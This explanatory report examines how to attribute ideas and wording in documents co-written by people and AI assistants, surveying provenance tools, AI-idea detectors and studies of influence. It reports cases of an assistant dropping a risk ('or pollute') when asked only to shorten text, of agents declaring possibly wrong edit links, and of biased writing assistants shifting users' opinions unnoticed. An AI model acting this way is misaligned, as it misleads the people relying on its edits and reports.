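In the pumping station's log, the assistant introduced contamination as a risk on 4 March, and the engineer reworded it as "water quality during the works". Suppose the board approves the goal on 19 March but asks for a better account of the risks, so the engineer and the assistant keep editing. The table shows how the risk heading and the short description after it change. Each word is credited to whoever first wrote it, for as long as it stays in the text.

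| Revision | Text afterwards | Share of words | Who introduced what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: the assistant's draft | "Contamination: construction may pollute drinking water" | Assistant 100% | The assistant |
| 1. The engineer rewords it | "Water quality during the works: construction may discolour or pollute tap water" | Engineer 67%, assistant 33% | The assistant (polluted water) and the engineer (brown but harmless water) |
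| 2. The assistant narrows it | "Water quality during the works: construction may discolour tap water" | Engineer 70%, assistant 30% | The engineer |
| 3. The engineer merges it with "Supply interruption" | "Service during the works: construction may discolour tap water, or customers may lose water" | Engineer 50%, company template 29%, assistant 21% | The engineer (brown water and the grouping) and the asset manager (lost supply) |
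| 4. The assistant splits it into homes and hospitals | "Service to hospitals during the works: construction may discolour tap water, or customers may lose water" | Engineer 44%, assistant 31%, company template 25% | The same people, plus the assistant (treating hospitals separately) |
| 5. The engineer renames it | "Vulnerable customers: construction may discolour tap water, or customers may lose water" | Engineer 42%, company template 33%, assistant 25% | All of these, plus the engineer again (including patients at home) |

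After the first revision, only four of the twelve words are still the assistant's ("construction", "may", "pollute" and "water"), but the main risk is still the one it raised. "The assistant" is therefore a reasonable answer to "Who introduced it?" at this point, provided the log also notes that the engineer added the point about brown water.

The second revision is more dangerous. The engineer asks the assistant to shorten the entry, and it cuts "or pollute". The attribution shares barely change, but the entry now covers only the discoloured water that the engineer added, not harmful water. Its lineage still leads back to "contamination", even though it no longer covers that risk. The operations director accepted the wider version on 12 March, but nobody has accepted the shortened one.

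No single name is correct for the merged risk category. The asset manager raised the loss of supply, using the company's template, and the engineer raised brown water and decided that the two belonged together.

After the split, even the assistant's share of the words depends on which of two defensible rules is applied to copied text. The assistant repeats the same 14 words in an entry for homes and an entry for hospitals, adding two words to each. It wrote 31% of the hospital entry if copied words keep their original authors, and all of it if the person or system that makes a copy counts as its author.

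By the fifth revision, the only words left from the assistant are "construction", "may" and "water". None of them reflects its most recent contribution, which was a separate heading for the customers who can least do without water.

A log can handle merging and splitting if it never overwrites or deletes an entry. A merged risk gets a new entry with two links under "derived from", and a split risk gets two new entries, each linked to the same parent. Deciding when an ordinary edit needs a new entry is harder. One workable test is whether the edit changes which events the risk covers. Clear tap water carrying bacteria came under the heading after the first revision but not after the second, so the second revision created a different risk category under an unchanged heading. The removed part also needs an entry, as a rejected element.

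### Following lines and words

Programmers have tracked authorship for decades with version control, software that keeps every saved version of a set of files. Git, the most common version control system, has a command called "blame" that shows who last changed each line and in which version.

If the utility kept each risk on its own line, blame would attribute the line to the engineer after the first revision, the assistant after the second, and so on in turn. After the second revision, it would credit the assistant with the whole line, even though the assistant added no words in that revision. According to an older edition of the Git manual, blame also gives no information about deleted or replaced lines, so the reader has to find them by comparing versions with another command. Flöck points out in *Making Social Dynamics and Content Evolution Transparent in Collaboratively Written Text*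 (2016) that blame suits people looking for the cause of a software defect, but does not account for where the content came from.

WikiWho, which Flöck developed with Maribel Acosta for Wikipedia, follows individual words instead. It processes an article's versions in order and does the following for each one:

1. It splits the new version into paragraphs and looks for each of them in all earlier versions. The words in an identical paragraph keep their original authors.
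2. It splits the remaining paragraphs into sentences and searches for those in the same way.
3. It compares the words still left over with the leftover words of the previous version. Matching words keep their authors, and the current editor gets the rest.

In Flöck's example, the first version of a page is "One house." The second is "One house. Two trees." and the third is "One house. Three trees." WikiWho traces "One house." to the first version and "trees" to the second, so it credits the third editor only with "Three". If a vandal deletes a paragraph and someone restores it, WikiWho still credits the words to their original authors.

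Flöck starts with paragraphs and sentences because the same words can be part of different claims in different places. Suppose one editor adds "A theory is" in front of a statement, and another editor later adds the same three words in front of an unrelated statement. A tracker that compares only short runs of words may credit the first editor with both. Flöck argues that the second editor made a separate claim and should get credit for it. WikiWho separates the two claims only by checking the surrounding text, which is as close as it comes to tracking ideas.

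WikiWho identifies the origin of words accurately. An earlier version by Flöck and colleagues was right for 59.2% of words, and a rival system, Wikitrust, for 48.4%. *TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) reports 95% for WikiWho. *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (2016), a study of Wikipedia's debates about deleting articles, used WikiWho because it had beaten the previous best method by 10%. All these figures come from tests by WikiWho's developers, who knew of no other team that had checked such tools for correctness.

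Accuracy may also be lower for documents written with AI. Flöck observed that most Wikipedia edits change a small part of an article, and that people seldom rewrite long passages from scratch. An assistant asked to improve a section may replace every sentence in it. WikiWho then has no identical paragraphs or sentences to match, and may instead match words like "may" and "water" that the assistant would have used anyway.

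The list of deleted words is probably the most useful part of this work for the utility. Flöck and colleagues ran WikiWho over every article in the English Wikipedia and recorded 13.5 billion words and symbols, along with the versions that introduced, removed or restored each one. A similar record of the briefing would show that the assistant introduced "pollute" and later removed it, but not that the engineer had only asked for a shorter entry.

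### Linking the text to the prompt

*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes HaLLMark, a writing tool with GPT-4 built in that saves each prompt with its reply. When a writer pastes part of a reply into the text, HaLLMark colours the passage as AI-written and links it to the prompt. If the writer then rewords part of the passage, the reworded part loses its colour and counts as the writer's own.

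This rule causes the same problem as the first revision of the risk entry. Hoque and colleagues therefore let writers mark a passage by hand as "AI-influenced". They had tried to find such passages automatically by measuring how similar the text was to the AI's replies, but the writing experts on their team judged the results too unreliable.

Thirteen creative writers each wrote two short stories, one with HaLLMark and one with an ordinary chat window beside the text. AI-written words made up 13.7% of the stories written with the chat window and 3.5% of those written with HaLLMark. But the writers asked for new material about as often in both, averaging 5.7 and 6.3 prompts. They marked another 3% of the text as AI-influenced. One writer said watching the percentage "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine".

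Some of the writers may also have used fewer of the AI's ideas, which the study did not measure. But a writer can lower the percentage just by rewording. Hoque and colleagues mention that the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, sets a limit of 5% on AI-generated text. A limit like that gives people a reason to disguise where their text came from, even if they only mean to comply. If the utility gave its staff a similar limit, the engineer could meet it without changing any of the options or risks.

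A writer's sense of authorship can also increase as AI supplies more of the words. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote business documents in an editor that showed AI suggestions in grey and turned them black, like the writer's own text, once accepted. People who received suggestions in their own style took about five percentage points more of their text from the AI than people who received suggestions in a generic style, yet felt more strongly that the document was theirs.

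*DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the history than HaLLMark. It stores each piece of AI text with its author, the prompt and the AI's complete reply. Readers see marks that imitate paper and pencil. Masking tape covers AI text, and tears in the tape show where a person has inserted words. Readers can open the prompt from the eraser crumbs. A trace of glue shows where the writer discarded AI text, and clicking on it brings the text back.

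The glue mark keeps deleted AI text, so it can help readers trace an idea to the AI even when none of the AI's words remain. In an invented example by Siddiqui and colleagues, a student has the AI write an outline and then deletes it, but her finished essay follows the same structure. Counting the surviving words would give the outline no credit. Her teacher can open the glue mark and compare the outline with the essay, but has to notice the resemblance herself.

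DraftMarks labels text as human if it can match it to keystrokes, and labels everything else as AI, including anything pasted from another program. An engineer who retypes the assistant's list is therefore recorded as its author, as in Cursor's Agent Trace, but if she pastes in her own notes from last year, they are labelled as AI. The software saves a new version when a person removes at least ten characters from a piece of AI text, so it would not have saved one if the engineer had deleted the seven-letter word "pollute" from the assistant's text herself.

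Siddiqui and colleagues tested the marks on 70 people whose jobs involve writing. Half read an essay with the marks, and half read it with the AI's sentences highlighted and the chat log alongside. Readers with the marks answered an average of 4.29 out of seven questions correctly, compared with 2.86 for readers with the chat log. The chat-log group still felt almost as well informed, rating the information they had 5.24 out of 7, compared with 5.74 for the other group. An operations director who receives a briefing with a chat log attached may similarly believe she knows where its contents came from. The test used only one 600-word essay, and even readers with the marks got more than a third of the answers wrong.

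In earlier interviews, seven academic reviewers had shown little interest in such detail. One didn't mind AI in the writing but said, "I care about AI in the idea phase". DraftMarks helps with that only if the idea arrived as text inside the editor.

### Reactant's record of each request

Reactant, which Xiao (2026), in *Who Asked for This?*, presented in September 2026, records edits as an AI agent makes them, so nobody has to work them out later. The second revision of the risk entry would go like this:

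1. The engineer types a short tag beside the entry, in the document itself, with the name of an operation and an instruction, such as "edit: shorten". She can also mark the words the agent may change, or words it must leave exactly as they are.
2. She starts an agent such as Claude Code, which deals with the tags one at a time. Reactant saves a snapshot of the document before each request.
3. The agent edits a copy, then declares what it did. It lists each piece of text that it added, deleted or transformed into something else, and gives the positions.
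4. Reactant takes a second snapshot and checks the declaration against both. The listed text has to be where the agent says it is, and the declared edits have to turn the first snapshot into the second.
5. Reactant stores the request, the snapshots and the declaration, usually with the name of the model. A reader can then follow a word back through earlier wordings to the request behind each change.

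The other methods lack these declared links. If a proofreading agent corrects "recieved" to "received", WikiWho counts the corrected spelling as a new word by the proofreader. Reactant also credits the new spelling to the proofreading request, but keeps a link to the misspelt word it replaced. Comparing two snapshots alone cannot recover this link, because the text ends up the same whether the word was corrected or was deleted and the new one written independently.

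For the second revision, Reactant would be more informative than any of the other tools. A reader who clicked on the entry's history would see that someone had asked only for a shorter text and that the agent had responded by deleting "or pollute".

Xiao calls a record "verified" when the agent's declaration is consistent with the two snapshots. Suppose an agent had made the first revision. It could declare that it transformed "Contamination" into "Water quality during the works", or that it deleted one heading and added the other. Both declarations would pass the check because both lead to the same text, but the first implies that an old risk was renamed, and the second implies that a new risk was added. Xiao states that the links are "the agent's declarations, not proof of semantic correctness".

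Reactant also cannot identify the source of changes that people make outside it. When the document differs from the last recorded version, Reactant saves the difference as an "unbound" interval, with no request attached. The engineer typed the first, third and fifth revisions herself, so Reactant would save all three as unbound. A reader could see the text before and after each revision, but not who changed it or whether the engineer had pasted in a reply from the chatbot on her phone.

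These gaps are common even in Xiao's own demonstration, which traces the introduction of the paper about Reactant. Of the 62 recorded states in its history, 38 came from requests to an agent, 23 were unbound, and one was the starting text.

The complete record shows how Xiao, an agent and other researchers each contributed to the claim of "faster editing" in that introduction, but a reader asked "who introduced it?" would still have to choose one of them. Xiao had asked the agent to leave out the name of a cited paper and explain how Reactant "aligns with prior findings". The request did not mention speed. The agent chose that comparison and wrote the phrase, but the finding came from the cited paper, which an earlier request had brought in.

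The evidence that Reactant helps people in practice is thin. Three of Xiao's colleagues, all experienced academics, used it for over four months and each reported making at least 100 requests. One found that a puzzling passage in a paper written with a student came from a vague instruction, which had also led the agent to change another file. Another often asks an AI agent why a sentence was written the way it was, then checks the answer against the stored history. But Xiao collected these accounts mainly in informal conversations, with people who had chosen to keep using the tool. Xiao did not compare Reactant with other tools or report how often agents declare the wrong links.

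Reactant also works only on plain text files, such as the LaTeX and Markdown files that programmers and scientists use. A utility that writes its briefings in Word would have to change how it writes them to use Reactant.

### What breaks each method

None of the five methods records who suggested something in a meeting. The other common problems affect each method differently.

| Method | Someone pastes text from another tool | The assistant summarises a section | A small edit changes the meaning |
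|---|---|---|---|
| Git's blame | Usually credits the person who pasted it | Credits the assistant with every line it changed | Credits the whole line to the last editor |
| WikiWho | Credits the person who pasted it | Credits the assistant with all words that don't match the old text | Credits only the changed words |
| HaLLMark | Leaves it unmarked, unless the writer marks it by hand | Keeps the prompt, but doesn't trace each point to the original text | Relabels the changed words as the writer's |
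| DraftMarks | Labels it as AI, whoever wrote it | Keeps the prompt and the full reply | May save no new version |
| Reactant | Records an unexplained interval | Keeps the request and the agent's declared links, which may be wrong | Shows the request, if there was one |

Summaries are especially likely to obscure who supplied an idea. If the assistant condenses two pages of risks into five lines, each line may combine several people's suggestions in the assistant's own words. The assistant can also leave out a suggestion, and a reader who has only the summary can't tell that anything is missing.

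An edit elsewhere in the briefing can even change what a risk means without changing its wording. Suppose someone adds a sentence on the first page defining "the works" as the demolition of the old station. The risk "Water quality during the works" then no longer covers the months of construction that follow. Because the heading's words and their authorship are unchanged, all five methods would show that nobody had edited it.

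### Words, requests and ideas

Attribution survives repeated editing best when the utility wants to attribute words. If software has saved every version, it can usually establish who first typed a word and who deleted it, even after hundreds of edits. Rewording moves the credit to the last person who rephrased the text, which is correct for the wording but misleading about who supplied the idea.

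Editing requests survive if people make them in a tool that saves each request with the resulting change. They are often more useful than the edited wording because they show what somebody wanted. For example, a reader who sees both a request to shorten the risk entry and the deletion of "or pollute" has reason to think the edit removed a risk by mistake, which neither record would show alone.

The attribution of ideas survives repeated editing only partly. Software can track how a passage changed, but a person has to judge whether it still describes the same risk. That judgement is easiest on the day of the change, while the engineer who merged two headings still knows why she did it. Later she may well remember the whole category as her own, and without a saved history an investigator would have to guess where it came from using the finished text.

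The utility should therefore not keep a running percentage of AI content for its framing elements. The figure for the final risk entry is 25% or 83%, depending on who gets credit for the words the assistant copied in the fourth revision, and the operations director could not use either number to decide what to check. A percentage may still be useful to a publisher that limits AI wording.

It would be better to record an element's first appearance once, never alter that line, and add each later change in meaning below it. The history of "Vulnerable customers" would then look like this:

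- **First appearance, 4 March:** the assistant lists contamination.
- **5 March:** the engineer rewords it and adds brown but harmless water. The operations director accepts this version on 12 March.
- **20 March:** the assistant removes polluted water after a request to shorten the entry. Nobody has approved the removal.
- **23 March:** the engineer merges the entry with "Supply interruption", which the asset manager introduced.
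- **24 March:** the assistant separates hospitals from homes.
- **25 March:** the engineer widens "hospitals" to all vulnerable customers.

An edit that changes what the element covers needs a line, but spelling and grammar corrections don't. Such a change should also reopen the "adopted by" field, so that the operations director sees the entry for 20 March before the board does.

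## Can the source of an idea be detected from the text?

An investigator who has only the finished briefing, and no saved drafts or chats, might hope that software could tell who supplied the ideas. A newspaper dispute in August 2026 raised the same question. The Wall Street Journal had published an op-ed in which Stanley Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor, accused the US Treasury of buying back long-term bonds to hold down interest rates. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, classified the whole piece as AI-generated. Druckenmiller told a reporter, "I write everything using AI now" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*).

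Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's opinion pages, replied that what matters is whether an op-ed "reflects an author's original argument". Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IDEALENS*, note that Gigot offered no evidence, such as chat logs, of how Druckenmiller had written his op-ed. Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism, contacted 24 American newspapers, and none of the editors who replied would accept an AI-written op-ed.

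### Wording detectors answer another question

Developers usually build a detector by training a model on texts labelled as human or AI, much as they would build a spam filter (Fortune, 2025). The detector then predicts which group a new text more closely resembles. Some detectors now do this very well. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 control pages.

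AI-writing detectors also flag human work that AI has only reworded. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had AI refine the abstracts of research papers from 2013–2015, before chatbots could have supplied the ideas. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged 64% and 38% of the refined abstracts, respectively.

Writers whose articles are flagged as AI-generated often respond that the ideas are their own. The AI detector Pangram attributed over 70% of a New York Times essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert to AI. Alpert denies using AI at all and told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, that his articles reflect "my own ideas, clinical experience, and perspectives". Pangram also flagged an op-ed by a Berkeley mathematics professor, who says she used AI only to edit, according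 to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners*. The score for Alpert's essay is evidence against his denial, but Pangram can't determine whose ideas either article contains.

Even a score for wording is easy to misread. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) asks whether "98% AI-generated" means the probability that AI generated the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, also distinguishes classifying a text from attributing it to the process that produced it. He has a personal interest in the subject because Pangram flagged several of his own articles as AI-written. He told The Dartmouth that AI made his writing more efficient but did not replace his judgement (*Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’*,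 2026).

### How IdeaLens removes the wording

IdeaLens, which Rajendhran and colleagues released in October 2026, tries to detect idea provenance whoever wrote the words. It works like this:

1. A language model decides what kind of document it has, such as a news article or a blog post, and reduces it to an outline. Each item pairs a discourse role, meaning the job a passage does, with a short description of its content. Druckenmiller's op-ed became 17 items, including a "Rebuttal" of the Treasury's reasons and a "Recommendation" to limit the buybacks.
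2. For training, another model paraphrases the outline without seeing the original document. This removes phrases that the outline copied and gives every outline much the same style.
3. IdeaLens learns from about 842,000 paraphrased outlines to predict whether Pangram had labelled the original document as human or AI.
4. Given the outline of a new document, IdeaLens estimates the probability that the ideas came from AI. It flags the document if the estimate passes a threshold, which the researchers set so that it would flag 1% of a separate set of 80,000 human documents.

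Nobody has a large collection of documents whose ideas have a known source, so the third step borrows Pangram's labels. Rajendhran and colleagues assumed that a document's words and ideas usually come from the same source. Pangram's labels describe the words, but IdeaLens is trained without the original words, so it has to predict the labels mainly from the content. The approach is clever, but some labels will be wrong, for example where a person wrote up an AI system's ideas.

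To check that using outlines made the difference, the researchers trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels. ProseLens behaved much like Pangram. The researchers also ran Pangram 4 on the paraphrased outlines of human-written documents. It classed only 0.3% of that text as human, so the outlines can have kept little of the original style.

### Tests where ideas and words have different authors

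One test, IdeaShift, began with 500 web documents, 237 written by people and the rest by AI. GPT-5.6 models wrote new versions of each document from six increasingly detailed prompts. AI wrote every word of the new versions, but the more detailed prompts contained more of the original author's plan.

| What the AI writer received | IdeaLens flags, human plan | IdeaLens flags, AI plan | Pangram 4 flags, human plan |
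|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 94.9% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Also the genre, audience and tone | 91.1% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Also the central theme | 86.1% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Also the order of discourse roles | 78.9% | 96.6% | 99.6% |
| The theme and the full outline | 23.6% | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| The full outline, with an instruction to add nothing | 6.8% | 98.5% | 92.4% |

IdeaLens's flag rate depended on whose plan it was, since detailed AI plans did not lower it. But the rate fell steeply only when the prompt contained the content of each point. When people supplied only the topic and central theme, IdeaLens still flagged 86% of the documents. So if the asset manager at the water utility sets the goal but the assistant works out the options and risks, IdeaLens will probably still flag the briefing.

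The human plans were also more complete than what most people type into a chatbot before asking for a draft. A model had extracted the plans from finished articles, including 15 separate points from one restaurant review.

TwiceTold tests the opposite case, in which AI supplies the ideas and people write the text. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 50 short stories, and 17 computer science students and academics wrote their own versions from outlines alone. They worked in person to make secret AI use harder. IdeaLens flagged 68% of their stories, while Pangram 4 flagged 8%. With so few stories, the true rate for IdeaLens could be anywhere from 54% to 79%.

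IdeaLens missed 16 stories, 12 of which contained fantasy or speculative elements. The writers of the missed stories had generally followed the outline but added events or details of their own. Colleagues who develop an assistant's suggestion over two weeks would add much more. IdeaLens also relied partly on names that AI often uses, such as "Mara". When the researchers replaced the names of characters and places, the average estimated probability of AI ideas fell from 80% to 69%.

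Across all the tests where ideas and words had different authors, IdeaLens had an accuracy of 81.3% and Pangram 4 had 25.9%. The IdeaLens figure is the average of 94.7% on twelve sets of human ideas in AI words and 68% on TwiceTold, so TwiceTold's 50 stories count for half of it. When the ideas and words had the same author, IdeaLens scored 95.3% and Pangram scored 98.5%.

### Asking a chatbot instead

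A specially trained detector may already be unnecessary. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models a single document and prompted them to judge separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. Several of the researchers had also worked on IdeaLens. On the TwiceTold stories, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 98% of the ideas to AI. It probably hadn't memorised the stories, because its training data ends in June 2026, before IdeaLens came out.

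Accuracy depends on the model, however. On the same stories, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 64% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Argon only 30%. Unlike IdeaLens, these models also give reasons. For a story about a lantern and a firefly, Fable 5.2 took the stock choices and the stated moral as signs of AI ideas, and the grammatical slips as signs of a human writer. An investigator can dispute such reasons, but they describe only the text, not how anyone wrote it.

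*Triospect* (2026) also measures content and expression separately, but it is designed to detect AI text that someone has disguised. It would not show whose idea an honest colleague had written up.

### What a flag is worth

How far to trust a flag depends on the base rate, the share of documents in which AI supplied the ideas. Nobody seems to have measured this for board briefings, so the example below uses two rates for AI wording instead. The low rate, 0.3%, comes from *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), in which Pangram found AI text in 105 of 32,516 reports that financial analysts issued in 2023 and 2024. The high rate is 31.1%, which Desai and colleagues cite as the AI-generated share of good-quality web text in August 2026.

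In tests, IdeaLens flagged 91.1% of documents when AI supplied both the ideas and the words, and 5.3% when AI only worded a person's ideas.

1. At the low rate, AI supplied the ideas in 30 briefings, and IdeaLens flags about 27 of them.
2. People supplied the ideas in the other 9,970, and IdeaLens wrongly flags about 528 of those.
3. Only 27 of the 555 flags are right, or 5%.
4. At the high rate, IdeaLens flags about 2,833 of 3,110 briefings with AI ideas and 365 of the other 6,890, so 89% of the flags are right.

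The next table shows the same calculation for briefings that people worded themselves, and for Fable 5.2, using its error rates from a smaller sample of documents.

| Detector and wording | Flags AI ideas | Flags human ideas | Flags that are right, at 0.3% | Flags that are right, at 31.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdeaLens, AI wording | 91.1% | 5.3% | 5% | 89% |
| IdeaLens, human wording | 68% | 0.6% | 25% | 98% |
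| Fable 5.2, AI wording | 89.2% | 0.7% | 28% | 98% |

When AI ideas are rare, even the better detector's flags are usually wrong. Missing flags can also mislead, since at the high rate about 13% of the human-worded briefings that IdeaLens did not flag would still contain AI ideas.

These error rates are averages and may not apply to briefings. IdeaLens wrongly flagged from almost none to 14% of the ideas in each of the twelve sets of human ideas in AI words. It also does worse with newer models. It detected 97% of stories by the older models but only 51–79% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

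### When an ordinary risk list looks like AI's

Rajendhran and colleagues also examined which outline items IdeaLens scored as human or AI. They had language models describe 79 features that seemed to separate the two, then tested them on new documents, where 64 differed in the expected direction. Items tended to score as more human when they named a source the reader could find, compared something with a named alternative or admitted a drawback. They tended to score as more AI-like when they could apply to any similar subject, promised every benefit at once or gave advice that would suit any problem.

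One sign of an AI idea is that it "could be about anything", which is a problem for risk lists because organisations want them to be conventional. "Supply interruption" and "cost overrun" would suit almost any waterworks, but "supply interruption" came from a company template that the asset manager used. The assistant had read the maintenance reports and could mention a particular pump and a particular winter, which would make its suggestions look more human.

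Neither mistake is certain to happen. IdeaLens flagged only 0.6% of human documents in the ordinary tests, though many of the documents must have contained conventional ideas. But it was trained on eight kinds of web document, including news articles, personal blogs and user reviews, and none was a board briefing or a list of risks. A utility would have to test IdeaLens on its own briefings from before 2022 to know how often it flags them.

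### Whole documents and single options

A decision log needs to record the source of each option or risk, whereas IdeaLens classifies a whole document. Rajendhran and colleagues trained it on texts of at least 500 words so that each would contain enough ideas. It detected 95% of AI documents from their full outlines, but 60% when they had it score each outline item separately and combined the results. A single option would provide even less information.

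The pumping station briefing is also the kind of document that Rajendhran and colleagues left out of IdeaLens's training. They discarded texts that Pangram labelled as mixed, and IdeaLens can answer only "human" or "AI". In one test, AI systems wrote reviews of research papers from a person's notes. IdeaLens gave these reviews an average score of 68.5 out of 100, compared with 77.1 for reviews written entirely by AI and 4.1 for human reviews that AI had polished. A middling score doesn't show which points came from the notes. Rajendhran and colleagues acknowledge that when people and models keep revising each other's ideas, it is unclear how finely to divide the credit.

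Some verdicts also change between runs, because the model that extracts the outline does not always divide a text the same way. Over five runs, 94% of randomly chosen documents from outside the training collection kept the same verdict, but only 52.5% of those near the threshold did. The extraction uses Google's Gemini, so a utility would have to send its confidential briefings to an outside company.

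### Starting an inquiry

IdeaLens gave Druckenmiller's op-ed a 98.3% probability of AI ideas, above its 86.3% threshold. Gigot could still be right, because Druckenmiller may have supplied the thesis and left the supporting points to AI. That division of work usually produced a flag in IdeaShift. He may also have made the same points for years, in which case the AI could have been repeating him. The outline includes an item about his past warnings on government spending, so a reader could compare the op-ed with his earlier speeches. His chat with the AI would be better evidence than the speeches or the score.

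*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) accepts that the Pangram detector can be accurate, but objects to treating its scores as signs of a text's origin that hold regardless of context. The same objection applies to IdeaLens, which measures how closely a set of ideas resembles what AI typically produces. Rajendhran and colleagues themselves say that nobody should use IdeaLens's predictions alone as conclusive evidence of AI use.

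It is therefore reasonable to start an inquiry because of a detector's score, but the score shouldn't settle where an idea came from. At a few cents a document, the utility could scan a thousand old briefings and look first at those with the highest scores, as long as it expected many false alarms. For each one, someone would have to find the chats and earlier drafts and ask the staff involved. If they find no other evidence, the log should still list "unknown" under "introduced by", with the score, the detector's version and the date under "evidence".

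## If a person wrote every word, can the framing still be the AI's?

A saved chat may show that the assistant suggested a risk and that the engineer rejected it, then wrote a different one in her own words. The decision log would correctly say that she introduced the second risk, but she may have thought of it only because she was arguing against the first.

### Judging suggestions instead of recalling ideas

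The 19 people interviewed for *Reactive Writers* had each written a short piece on whether social media is good for society. Whenever they paused for about two seconds, an assistant based on GPT-3 suggested a continuation. The researchers had set it to praise social media for some participants and criticise it for others, and told participants this only afterwards.

Writers usually begin by searching their memory for something to say. These participants did too, until a suggestion appeared and they stopped to read it. One said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." They then considered whether they agreed with the suggestion, which takes less effort than working out what they thought. Many accepted any suggestion that didn't contradict their views. They reworded it or added an example from their own lives, but usually kept its main idea.

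Suggestions that people rejected could also influence what they wrote. One participant disliked the assistant's cheerful tone and wrote counterarguments to its points, so its suggestions still determined the subject. Another admitted that "misinformation" and "hate speech" would not have come to mind unprompted. Participants still felt in control because they could delete or change anything, though they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

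The researchers also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, 462 of them without AI. They had a language model sort the essays and suggestions into 20 topics, such as addiction and loneliness. If a participant had seen a suggestion on a topic, the odds that the essay covered it were 3.97 times as high. In the text that participants wrote themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. For a topic that otherwise had a 20% chance of appearing, those ratios would correspond to chances of about 50% and 29%.

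The 1.65 is the best available measure of influence without copied text, but it may partly reflect topics people had already chosen. The assistant continued what they had typed, so someone who had started on addiction would have seen more suggestions about addiction. Comparing the experiment's groups avoids this problem, although the comparison includes text people accepted from the assistant. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, people with the positive one wrote more about global connections, and both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people without AI.

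### From biased assistants to ordinary ones

The sessions came from Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. Their 1,506 participants wrote more of what the assistant favoured and also moved towards its opinion in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found the same shift in attitudes in two further experiments with 2,582 people. An earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, adds that most participants were unaware of the bias. The newer study builds on the 2023 one, according to Scientific American. Mor Naaman of Cornell worked on both and on *Reactive Writers*, so the three are less independent than studies by separate teams.

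Nobody has told the water utility's assistant to favour one kind of pump, but an assistant may change someone's mind without having an opinion. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people talked aloud with an AI. Compared with a control group, a version that argued for one side moved their opinions by 0.96 points on a scale from −5 to 5, and a version not meant to steer them moved them by 0.37. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, and 31% did after talking to a balanced one. The study had no group without a chatbot, so some of its 83 participants might have changed their minds anyway.

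Much also depends on how the writer works with the AI. *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (2025) tested the hypothesis that autocomplete would reduce the number of new ideas, and found that it did not necessarily do so. Writers had the most new ideas when they and the AI built on each other's ideas, and nearly as many when they led the session. They had the fewest when most of the ideas came from the AI.

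All this evidence comes from people writing or talking about public issues. An engineer knows far more about pumps than most people know about the effects of social media, so she may be harder to steer. But she may have less reason to resist, since a list of risks seldom contradicts anyone's opinions.

### How a question shapes the answer

The engineer also influences the assistant, often through the wording of a single question. Rewording a question without changing its meaning can change a language model's answer, as it changed people's answers in the disease problem.

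Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights for *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. Each scenario had two prompts asking whether to go ahead with something. One gave the chance of success, such as 80%, and the other gave the matching chance of failure, 20%. Seven models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

The answer changed in 32.4% of the comparisons, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. Most often, the answer was uncertain when the prompt mentioned success and no when it mentioned failure. The rate of change ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for the older GPT-4o-mini, and was 33.4% for GPT-5. In a smaller test, the rate fell from 34.2% to 6.7% when the probability was first put into a standard form.

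This weakness can affect how an assistant assesses an option already on the list, even if the assistant is generally accurate. *FramingQA* (2026) gave nine open models leading questions and misleading premises about law, medicine, finance and robotics, and found that models could do well on each wording and still answer inconsistently from one wording to another.

Medicine offers a closer comparison for the list itself, because possible diagnoses are rather like risk categories, and proposed tests like options. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) had AI models list diagnoses and next steps for 61 published hospital cases, first from the case alone and then with a clinician's lists included. The second time, they told the models to still do their own analysis. The table shows how often the model's list shared at least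 three items with the clinician's.

| List | Case alone | With the clinician's lists |
|---|---|---|
| Possible diagnoses | 65.8% | 93.5% |
| Next steps | 20.3% | 53.8% |

When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, although part of that gain was probably copying. When the list omitted it, the models included it less often, by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while some models that reasoned longer lost almost nothing. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the lost accuracy in all three models tested.

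If the asset manager pastes her three risk headings into the prompt, the assistant will probably return them and may be less likely to add flooding. The log would rightly credit her with the three headings, but it would not show if her prompt had kept the assistant from adding flooding.

### How one option passes back and forth

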